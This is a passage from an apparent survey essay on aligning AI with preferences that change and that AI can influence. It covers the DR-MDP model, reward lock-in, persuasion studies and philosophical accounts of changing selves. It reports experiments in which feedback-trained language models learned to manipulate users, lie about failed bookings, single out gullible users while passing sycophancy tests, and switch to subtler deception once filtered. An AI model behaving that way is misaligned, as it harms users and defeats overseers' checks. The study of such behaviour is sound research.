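Developers also write down how their models should behave, and revise these documents as circumstances change. OpenAI's version is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four recent revisions:

| Date | Days since the previous one listed | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | – | Principles for agents that act in the world, and a new order of authority among instructions |
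| October 27, 2025 | 45 | Guidance on delusions and mania, and on respecting users' ties to other people |
| December 18, 2025 | 52 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | 243 | Guidance on false premises and the model's own limits, and removal of outdated advice |

Such revisions resemble restarts in that an old rule stops applying on a particular date instead of gradually losing weight. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), they respond to public feedback, problems found inside the company, policy changes and new products. This makes them more like restarts triggered by a detected change than restarts scheduled every n rounds. Unlike a restart, a revision leaves most of what came before in place.

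Revising a specification changes the learner's target, whereas restarting a bandit algorithm discards only the learner's estimate of it. People decide on the new wording by argument and approval. Bandit theory can't be used to work out how often they should do this, because its formulas balance noise against drift in ratings. A new text also doesn't change a model's behaviour immediately. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe its models as they should be zero to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind it.

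A written standard, however, can treat some lessons differently from others, while discounting and preservation treat them all alike. OpenAI's Model Spec lets users override defaults such as tone, but not its hard rules. A rule against helping someone build a bomb stays in force even if no recent feedback mentions bombs, while OpenAI can change its advice on style at any time.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update in April 2025, but the document has no effect on a launch unless somebody checks the model against it. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible.

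## A formal model of preferences that AI can influence

Sincere feedback can mislead a developer. If an assistant changes what its users want, they may approve of answers they would once have rejected. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of this situation called the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

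An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system whose actions affect the situation it will face next. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward according to one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's evaluative state θ, which covers everything that affects how they judge the system's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. If s is the current situation and a the system's action, the model needs two functions:

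- *T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)* is the probability that the situation becomes s′ and the person's evaluative state becomes θ′.
- *R_θ(s, a, s′)* is the reward that a person in evaluative state θ would assign to that step.

In a DR-MDP, the action a helps determine the next θ, whereas with oblivious change θ would follow the same course whatever the system did. The model also lets a person in any evaluative state judge any step, including steps that happen when they are in a different state, so we can ask what someone thinks today of how an assistant might treat them after their mind has changed.

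### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob assigns −100 to a round in which the system shows him conspiracy theories and 10 to a round in which it does nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he assigns 100 to being shown them and −100 to the system doing nothing.

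Suppose the system maximises approval as Bob feels it at the time. Over H rounds, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), because only the first round meets with his disapproval. Doing nothing earns 10H. Over two rounds, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0, but over three, influence wins by 100 to 30. The advantage then grows by 90 with every further round. Here are the totals for ten rounds:

| Policy | Approval at the time | Judged throughout by natural Bob | Judged throughout by influenced Bob |
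|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always influence | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he stops being one. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every evaluative state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous. More data about his preferences would not resolve this, because the system is already assumed to know both sets of preferences exactly.

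The numbers don't justify siding with natural Bob, though most readers will. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with identical mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when she is tired, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her every time. Many people would favour influence in this case. A rule based only on the structure of the problem must treat Bob and Diana alike, so if these intuitions are right, it gets at least one of them wrong.

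A defender of real-time approval could reply that if the numbers are correct, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is best, since he gains far more than he loses. This reply assumes that one can add up rewards over time and that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob. Another reply is that natural Bob should have objected more strongly, say with a reward of −1,000,000, if he cared about the long run. But influenced Bob could then inflate his numbers too, and this could go on forever.

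One can also treat Bob's evaluative state as part of the situation and write a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues point out that this either amounts to choosing real-time approval or leaves open which version of Bob should judge each round.

### How regret scores successful influence

Dynamic regret compares each action with the best one under the person's current rewards. If the system always influences Bob, its regret in the first round is 110, because he gives influence a reward of −100 and would have given doing nothing a reward of 10. From the second round on, he wants to be influenced, so the total stays at 110 however many rounds follow. When rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in bandit theorems, that total is 0.55. The best guarantees for ordinary non-stationary bandits allow regret in the thousands over a million rounds.

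A system that does nothing has a dynamic regret of zero, which is slightly better than the score for influencing Bob. But the difference per round approaches zero as the deployment gets longer, and both systems count as excellent trackers. Influencing Bob scores clearly better on policy regret, which includes how Bob would have reacted to another course of action. Doing nothing has a policy regret of 700 over ten rounds.

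A system that influences people's preferences can make them easier to track. The lower bound on regret rises with the drift rate, so a system that kept preferences from changing would reduce that bound. If regret fell over a year, a developer couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the system had become better at tracking its users' preferences or had made those preferences easier to track.

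### Locking in initial preferences

Judging every round by the preferences the person had at the start removes the system's incentive to change them, but it also gives the system a reason to reverse any later change. This works if Bob starts in his natural state, because the system never shows him conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing them, and the system would pull him back if he lost interest for some other reason. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It resembles the value lock-in that ProgressGym warns about, but it concerns one person instead of a society.

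The paper's more realistic example is a therapy chatbot that records what Charlie approves of and then trains on that record. If he endorses unhealthy thought patterns when the chatbot records his approval, it will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Periodic retraining may not help, because if the chatbot has kept his preferences from changing, he will express the same ones again.

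*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds the same mechanism into a simulation in which every person has an assistant that stores a model of their values. The more someone uses the assistant, and the more convincing it is, the more it pulls their values back towards that model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in whole groups, in which language models learn from human preferences while their answers influence those preferences.

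Serving a person's initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to write, and once he becomes a poet, he hates it. He now rates every round at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his initial preferences.

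### Eight notions of alignment

We can only tell whether a system influenced someone if we know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of inaction as the baseline. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal under it makes the person's evaluative states evolve differently than they would under inaction. This definition includes side effects, so a system can have this incentive even if nothing in its training refers to people's preferences.

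They compare eight objectives. The third column assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the deployment lasts more than two rounds.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Effect on Bob | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Influences him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every round | Influences him | Ignores all earlier objections |
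| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in initial preferences, or serves a goal the person has come to hate |
| Natural-shifts reward | The one the person would have had at each moment without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on their natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their judgment develops | Leaves him alone | May permit little except inaction |
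| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one round ahead | Leaves him alone | Limits what the system can do, and still allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | That of one evaluative state chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody must decide which state is correct |
| ParetoUD | That of every state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Inaction may be the only acceptable policy |

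ParetoUD stands for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every evaluative state they could reach. The system then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve by one state's standards without making it worse by another's. This protects both versions of Bob from anything worse than inaction, but it also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana, because tired Diana objects.

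Existing methods roughly correspond to several rows of the table. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or air of authority has already influenced them. The paper's examples are toy problems, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

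*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on influence rather than a ninth way to choose the judge. A system may shift a person's preferences by at most B in total over a given period, and by at most δ in any one step, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. B resembles the variation budget V from bandit theory, but it restricts how much change the system may cause, whereas V is an assumption about how much the world changes. The rule would limit harm to Bob without requiring anyone to decide which of his preferences are right. However, it would limit the benefit to Diana just as much, and someone would still have to choose B and the baseline.

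### Short and long horizons

Researchers have disagreed about whether a system should plan far ahead. Some advise short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others report that longer ones remove it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- *More kinds of influence become possible.* A system that plans two rounds ahead can't discover a strategy that takes ten.
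- *Influence has more time to pay off.* With Bob, it becomes worthwhile at the third round.
- *Long-term costs become visible.* Clickbait wins a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that looks one round ahead chooses it and one that looks further ahead may not.

They prove a general result about the second effect. Suppose a person has two possible evaluative states, one action irreversibly moves them from the first to the second, and the environment has no randomness. If the average approval available after the change exceeds the best available without it, real-time reward will favour influence once the horizon is long enough.

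When the benefit of influence wears off, lengthening the horizon and shortening it may both be unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, influence earns −10 in each of the first two rounds, then 9 in the third, falling by one every round after that. Doing nothing earns 1 a round, and the system has to stick with its first choice. Influence earns more in total over horizons of 6 to 15 rounds, but not over shorter or longer ones. A real system can also influence people in several ways at once. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, but a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a recommender to learn to create addictive habits.

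### Simulated users

The toy examples show which policies are optimal, but not whether training would find them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested this with simulated users whose preferences change in response to what they see. One recommender maximised approval at the time, while another also incurred a penalty for shifting preferences. The table shows how each scored, depending on which preferences one uses to judge its recommendations:

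| Preferences used to judge | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A developer who measured only current approval would conclude that the penalty made the recommender about 30% worse. But judged by users' initial preferences, the recommender without the penalty was worthless. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how preferences change, so it is evidence about the objective, not about how easily real people's preferences change.

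Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did a similar test with language models. They repeatedly trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal that contributed to the GPT-4o rollback. Other language models played the users. The original model behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training:

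- *Therapy*: the model encouraged drug use, violence or theft when users wanted its support.
- *Booking*: after a booking had failed, the model claimed that it had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- *Advice*: the model left out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- *Politics*: the model agreed strongly with whatever the user believed.

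The advice setting comes closest to Bob's situation. Simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it at first and then rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the model earned more approval by changing what they did. In the other settings, it mostly exploited weaknesses users already had.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from background details that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it treated everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Such a problem would also hardly show up in an average over all users, or in regret, which adds up everyone's ratings.

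Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting it stopped the lies about successful bookings and led the model to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Training over up to ten steps produced no more harm than training over one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so this result is weak evidence against the theory about horizons.

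Simulated users may also reward bad behaviour too readily. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users in experiments on personalised training and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic and more alike. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback isn't always realistic, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, since a model can learn to single them out.

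### Experiments with people

To test whether AI systems can shift real people's views, researchers have mostly told a system to persuade. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On a 100-point scale of agreement, GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points towards its assigned position compared with a control group, and Grok-3 moved them 9.1.

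Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues think the versions are about equal in scale and attribute the difference to later training. A developer who updates a deployed assistant can therefore change how persuasive it is without making it larger. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. Asking the model for facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with asking it to be persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people do as well as what they say.

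In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how wrong various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average of the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Among 26 people with low initial ratings, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

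This design makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is also where unusually high or low ratings tend to move when people answer again. The control ratings started near the middle, at about 5.5, so they would show little of this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation, but the sample is small.

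AI can also influence people's preferences when nobody intends to persuade them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a stranger, both instructed to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI for such a conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

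However, about 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the other group had chosen AI beforehand. Most of the gap therefore arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again, not because talking to the chatbot made people more willing to choose AI. A 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI provides better evidence of a shift towards AI. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. This is close to what the DR-MDP describes, since using the system changed how much people wanted to use it.

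### Size and persistence

Persuasion experiments may greatly overstate AI's effect on people's views in everyday use, because they pay people to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some users to eight weeks with a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation.

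| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for a specific proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom arose. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treated users never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't explain everything, since the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who received a persuasive message because of the treatment. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but showed no sign of a larger effect. A brief remark in a conversation about something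 else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Users also rated the persuasive version as more biased and were less inclined to keep using it. In a further test, a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer scored the subtle replies well above openly persuasive ones. Training on approval might therefore discourage heavy-handed persuasion. But it would not discourage influence that people come to like, as in Bob's case, or flattery, which they enjoy from the start.

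Velez and colleagues list reasons a determined company might achieve more. Their instructions were deliberately restrained, they did not train the model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. But they chose an issue on which people's opinions should be easy to change, and they paid people to use the chatbot often.

Flattering advice may also entrench people's views less than many fear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants AI advice in 30 decision environments. The advice was sycophantic, but it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. This result is consistent with users learning from the advice and, on average, correcting for its flattery.

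Estimates of how long the effects last vary. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Teng and colleagues found no decline after two weeks. We would expect partial fading if people have settled dispositions that events disturb only temporarily, as the panel studies suggest. But a deployed assistant doesn't stop after one conversation. Bob also returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops influencing him, which is why the optimal policy is to never stop.

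An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, but about half the average lasting change that Lersch found over ten years. If only 36% of it lasted, that part would still equal about 21 months of change at Lersch's average pace. The comparison is rough, because Lersch averaged over hundreds of questions, and opinions about basic income are less settled than most. But it suggests that where attitudes change slowly on their own, even weak influence from an assistant could exceed the oblivious drift that the bandit theorems assume.

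## Which preferences have authority when people change

In bandit theory, the current mean rewards are correct by definition, and the learner's only task is to find out what they are. People's current preferences aren't automatically correct in this way. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. An assistant with low dynamic regret would place the order. Whether it should depends on whether her later wish counts for more than her earlier one, and why.

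### Past desires

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether people have any reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone may want to swim when the moon rises only if they still feel like it then. Other desires lack this condition, such as Parfit's imagined desire that Venice be saved whether or not he goes on caring about it. He tries to save the city and pays into a fund for it for fifty years, until a new passion makes him lose interest. If past desires count as much as present ones, and stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, his old concern for Venice could outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he has no wish to pay and never will again.

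His other example is about poetry. From age 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he would later want something else. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. If past desires count, he has a strong reason to write poems now, a conclusion he expects most people to find hard to believe.

Parfit's ambition has lapsed, so an assistant that discounted old feedback would rightly stop encouraging him to write. Derek, the would-be poet in Carroll and colleagues' adaptation, still has his ambition, but this most recent preference leads to a life he will reject once he has it. No amount of discounting old feedback would reveal this beforehand.

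Parfit treats desires that rest on value judgments separately. If people give up a desire because they now reject the ideal behind it, they can rationally ignore the old desire, unless they regard their change of mind as a corruption. The same applies to values they expect to have later. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity and frequent risks but believes that in twenty years he will value security and status. If the young man had to give his present and future desires equal weight, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his middle-aged self. Parfit considers this indefensible, because the young man would be treating values he finds contemptible as equal to values he finds justified. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change the argument, because someone who already believes that a particular later view will be better justified has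 in effect adopted it.

This defence of present values works best for the person who holds them. Bob, from the conspiracy theory example, has to act on what he now believes. But an assistant can see that both versions of Bob would defend their values in the same way, so it needs another reason to side with one of them.

### Experiences that change the judge

Some choices change the values that people would use to judge them. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and having it changes what they care about. Her imaginary example is an offer to become a vampire, and her main real example is having a first child. Prospective parents can learn how much joy and stress other parents report, but they can't learn what it will be like for them to love a particular child, and their decision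 may depend on that.

Asking people who have already made the choice is of limited help, because the choice may have changed their preferences. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of Paul's book on the subject, all your friends have become vampires and tell you that they love it. But they are no longer human, so they have vampires' preferences. A developer who surveys long-term users about an AI companion has the same difficulty if using the companion has changed what they want from companionship.

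Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by deciding whether they want to discover who they would become, whatever the experience is like. In a review of her book, *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) calls this answer surprising because it seems a person can have ordinary reasons for refusing to become a vampire. Paul's proposal also gives an assistant little authority to choose on someone's behalf, because people may differ in whether they value such a discovery.

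### Weighing different selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a way to take all of a person's values into account. He treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group, and the present self decides for the group. Each option leads to a certain life, and each self gives that life a value Uᵢ. The option's overall value is the weighted average

Σᵢ αᵢUᵢ

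where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person averages over the possibilities using their present beliefs.

In his main example, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She currently values self-direction too much to enjoy police work, but she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more. Her selves would value the two careers as follows:

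| Self | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 3 | 5 |
| Present | 3 | 5 |
| Future | 10 | 5 |

Suppose she ignores her past self and gives her present self a weight of α. Police work is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation is worth 5. If both selves have equal weight, police work wins by 6.5 to 5. If her present self has 80% of the weight, police work is worth only 4.4 and conservation wins. The two careers tie when α is 5/7, or about 71%.

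For a single round with Bob, the same rule assigns −100α + 100(1 − α) to influencing him and 10 to doing nothing. An assistant that followed it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist if α, the weight on his present self, were less than 45%.

This again assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale. One way to put different selves on a common scale is to set each one's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. Doing nothing would then score 1 in every round, while influence would score 0 in the first round and 1 in each later one, so influence would never score higher overall. Pettigrew rejects this rule because it lets people raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures, which pushes everything else up the scale. But the example shows how much the result depends on the choice of scale, which approval data can't settle.

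The result can also depend on how much detail the descriptions of outcomes include. In another of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child called Sophie is worth 2 and not adopting her is worth 1. But if the calculation distinguishes between Sophie turning out introverted and extroverted, adopting her is worth 0, because the value the parent gives each possibility swings between 6 and −10 as evidence about her arrives. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about, which is far more detail than a thumbs-up on a whole answer provides.

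Pettigrew's approach differs from dynamic regret in what it compares. Suppose one pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes you hate both but hate chocolate slightly less. You can take the first pill and then eat sorbet, or take the second and then eat chocolate. He says the first option is obviously better, because you will love what you eat. Dynamic regret favours the second, because you get the dessert you hate less and so have no regret, whereas after the first pill you would rather have had chocolate.

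### Adapting to a bad world

Pettigrew himself raises an objection that he calls Stoic. If all selves have equal weight, people should often change their values to suit their circumstances instead of improving their circumstances. Suppose an activist's past and present selves value life in an oppressive society at 2, and the past, present and future selves would all value life in the less oppressive society that activism could bring about at 4. If the activist could learn to accept the oppression, so that the future self valued life under it at 10, acceptance would score (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7, compared with 4 for activism. Pettigrew calls such a conclusion intolerable.

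He points out that giving no weight to selves who approve of oppression wouldn't cover milder cases, such as people who sell out. He instead gives a self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. If the activist's adapted self had a weight of 0.2 and the other two had 0.4 each, acceptance would score 3.6 and activism would score higher. This weighting also limits the influence of extreme future values, because the stronger they become, the less weight they get.

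Giving priority to similar values can also protect bad ones. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Fernanda, who currently wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that she will later want to give it to charity. If Fernanda must make a binding choice now, giving more weight to values close to her current ones favours the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since he doesn't claim to list every consideration that should affect the weights. But then the moral judgment determines the weights, and so decides the case before the formula is applied.

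Weighting by closeness can't distinguish Bob from Diana either. Any reason to protect Bob but nudge Diana to exercise must come from something the numbers don't include, such as whether the beliefs are true or how the change comes about.

### Testing criteria for acceptable change

Three common criteria are whether people would endorse a change beforehand, whether they endorse it afterwards, and whether it comes about through a legitimate process. One version of the third asks whether people could notice the change, examine the reasons for it and resist it. The table applies them to typical versions of several cases:

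| Change | Endorsed beforehand | Endorsed afterwards | Open to examination and resistance | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader learns that a trusted website invents stories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| A user becomes addicted to a gambling app | No | No | No | Unacceptable |
| A system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | No | Unacceptable |
| A trainer gets Diana to enjoy exercise | No | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
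| A socialist loses his ideals with age | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A parent comes to put a child first | Unclear | Yes | Only partly | Acceptable |

Learning and careful reflection usually meet all three criteria, and addiction usually meets none. Manipulation is harder to detect because successful manipulation often wins people's approval.

Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, which Pettigrew retells, strongly supports *endorsement beforehand*. Pyotr, a young socialist, signs a document that will give his inherited land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals, so he makes his wife Anna promise never to cancel the document, even if he asks her to. Years later he asks, and Parfit thinks she should refuse because, in an ethically important sense, he is not the man to whom she made the promise. But if Pyotr had started out selfish and made Anna promise to stop him from ever giving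 the land away, the same criterion would protect his selfishness against any later improvement. It would also forbid the trainer to nudge Diana. And it can approve a change that goes badly, as with Derek, who wants to become a poet but no longer wants to be one once he is.

Requiring people to be fully informed when they endorse a change would exclude some mistakes, but Paul's argument implies that nobody can meet this condition for transformative experiences.

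What happens to Bob would be acceptable under *endorsement afterwards*. Carroll and colleagues also describe an assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up truly content with her unhealthy food, although her earlier self would have been horrified. Pettigrew raises the same problem for nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. If a nudge changes people's values, they may judge it legitimate afterwards only because their values changed. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that people might be happy with whichever option they chose in a life-changing decision, so their later satisfaction doesn't show which option was better.

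Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, faces such a choice. She has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad of her choice. Since her future selves would be equally satisfied, Pettigrew lets her present preference for waiting decide. Later regret isn't a reliable sign that a choice was wrong, either. His character Cheragh knows that writing a novel would raise her literary standards until she wished she hadn't written it, but that doesn't make her new standards illegitimate.

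*A legitimate process* best explains why Bob's case seems worse than Diana's. But Parfit thinks Anna should keep her promise even if Pyotr loses his ideals through ordinary experience, with nobody deceiving him and every chance to reconsider. Conversely, hardly anyone would call it illegitimate when a parent comes to love a child, even though that love doesn't arise from examining reasons and few parents could resist it if they tried. A looser standard that forbids only deception and coercion would allow parental love, but it would also allow a gambling app that openly describes how it works.

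Requiring a change in preferences to meet all three criteria would therefore block some good changes, and accepting any change that meets just one would allow Bob's. A developer could still use the criteria to sort feedback. New preferences that meet all three are reasonably safe to follow, while approval that appears only after a system has influenced someone is weak evidence that the system did well.

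### The case for present preferences

The most direct argument for following present preferences is autonomy. Alice is an adult choosing her own meal, and an assistant that overrules her because of an old instruction treats her as if she couldn't change her mind. A defender of the old instruction could reply that people also exercise autonomy when they make binding plans. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have discussed preference change at length as a problem for rational choice but have hardly considered what it means for autonomy.

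The autonomy argument is stronger when the earlier preference belonged to someone else. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* notes that standard preference training fixes a model's target to what annotators preferred when they gave their judgments. A deployed model may then apply one group's old preferences to other people who never agreed to them.

Another reason not to hold on to old values is that they may be wrong. A system built on American attitudes of 1972 would have preserved a serious mistake about interracial marriage, and people today may be making moral mistakes that they can't yet see.

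But humility gives no particular reason to favor the latest preferences. Parfit finds the assumption that people grow wiser generally no more likely to be justified than the assumption that they grow less wise. He remarks that many poets get worse at selecting from their own work as they get older. If it is arrogant for people to trust their present certainty, because they are no more likely to be right now than at other times, it is also arrogant for them to assume they are more likely to be right than other people. The argument then supports giving equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right, not only to one person's values at different times.

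Following present preferences is therefore easiest to defend when a choice is reversible and mainly affects the person making it. If Alice regrets her meal, she can return to her rule tomorrow.

### The case for fixed principles

When a rule such as refusing to help with poisoning is a fixed principle, it doesn't depend on recent ratings. At least in the area it covers, a fixed principle also removes the incentive to influence people to gain approval, since changing Bob's mind can't make a forbidden action acceptable. And people sometimes need protection from their own later wishes, as Pyotr and Alice both recognise.

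Somebody has to choose the principles, and a mistake in them will last as long as they do. A system that enforced the moral rules of 1972 would have been worse than one that kept up with public opinion. This problem is less serious for principles about how a system may affect people than for principles about what people should value. For example, a ban on deceiving users lets them abandon almost any belief they hold. It would also have protected campaigners trying to change opinion on interracial marriage.

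Written principles still need interpretation and occasional revision, but someone has to propose each change and answer objections. When a learner follows ratings instead, a million thumbs-ups can change its behaviour without anyone deciding that it should change. The amendment process slows the correction of bad rules, but it also makes it harder for a system to justify its behaviour with approval it created itself.

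### Standards instead of preferences

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that the target is what people prefer and have disagreed about when or how far to follow it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that assumption. They describe the dominant "preferentist" approach as a combination of three claims:

- Preferences represent human values adequately.
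- Being rational means maximising the satisfaction of one's preferences.
- AI systems should follow the preferences of one or more people in order to be safe and act in accordance with human values.

They propose that AI systems instead follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They also propose that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on these standards.

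An AI tutor's students might increasingly prefer finished essays to advice on writing their own. A bandit learner would treat this as drift and follow it. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view, the tutor's job is to help students learn, and it should keep doing that unless students, teachers and others agree to change what tutors are for. Preferences still matter as evidence. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, those who hold this view regard them as proxies for values, norms and reasons. Annotators who compare two answers are judging which better meets the standard for that kind of answer, not necessarily reporting what users want. A change in ratings could mean that the standard has changed, or only that people are applying it differently.

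In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment, most of them highly cited. The majority relied heavily on preferences without defining values at all, which suggests that the preferentist approach is common. This is evidence about how researchers have worked and doesn't show that the approach is wrong.

A defender of preferences can reply that standards change too. What people expect of teachers and doctors shifts over the decades, so a developer still has to decide whether the old or the new standard has authority. Negotiation also depends on what the negotiators want, and powerful groups may get their way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that negotiation differs from adding up ratings because people have to justify a standard to others who must live with it. A student who enjoys getting finished essays may still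 find it hard to argue that a tutor should provide them.

On questions of taste, such as whether answers should be brief or detailed, only present preferences seem to matter. A role standard could require the assistant to follow them, and bandit methods would then remain useful within the limits the standard sets.

### When groups move apart

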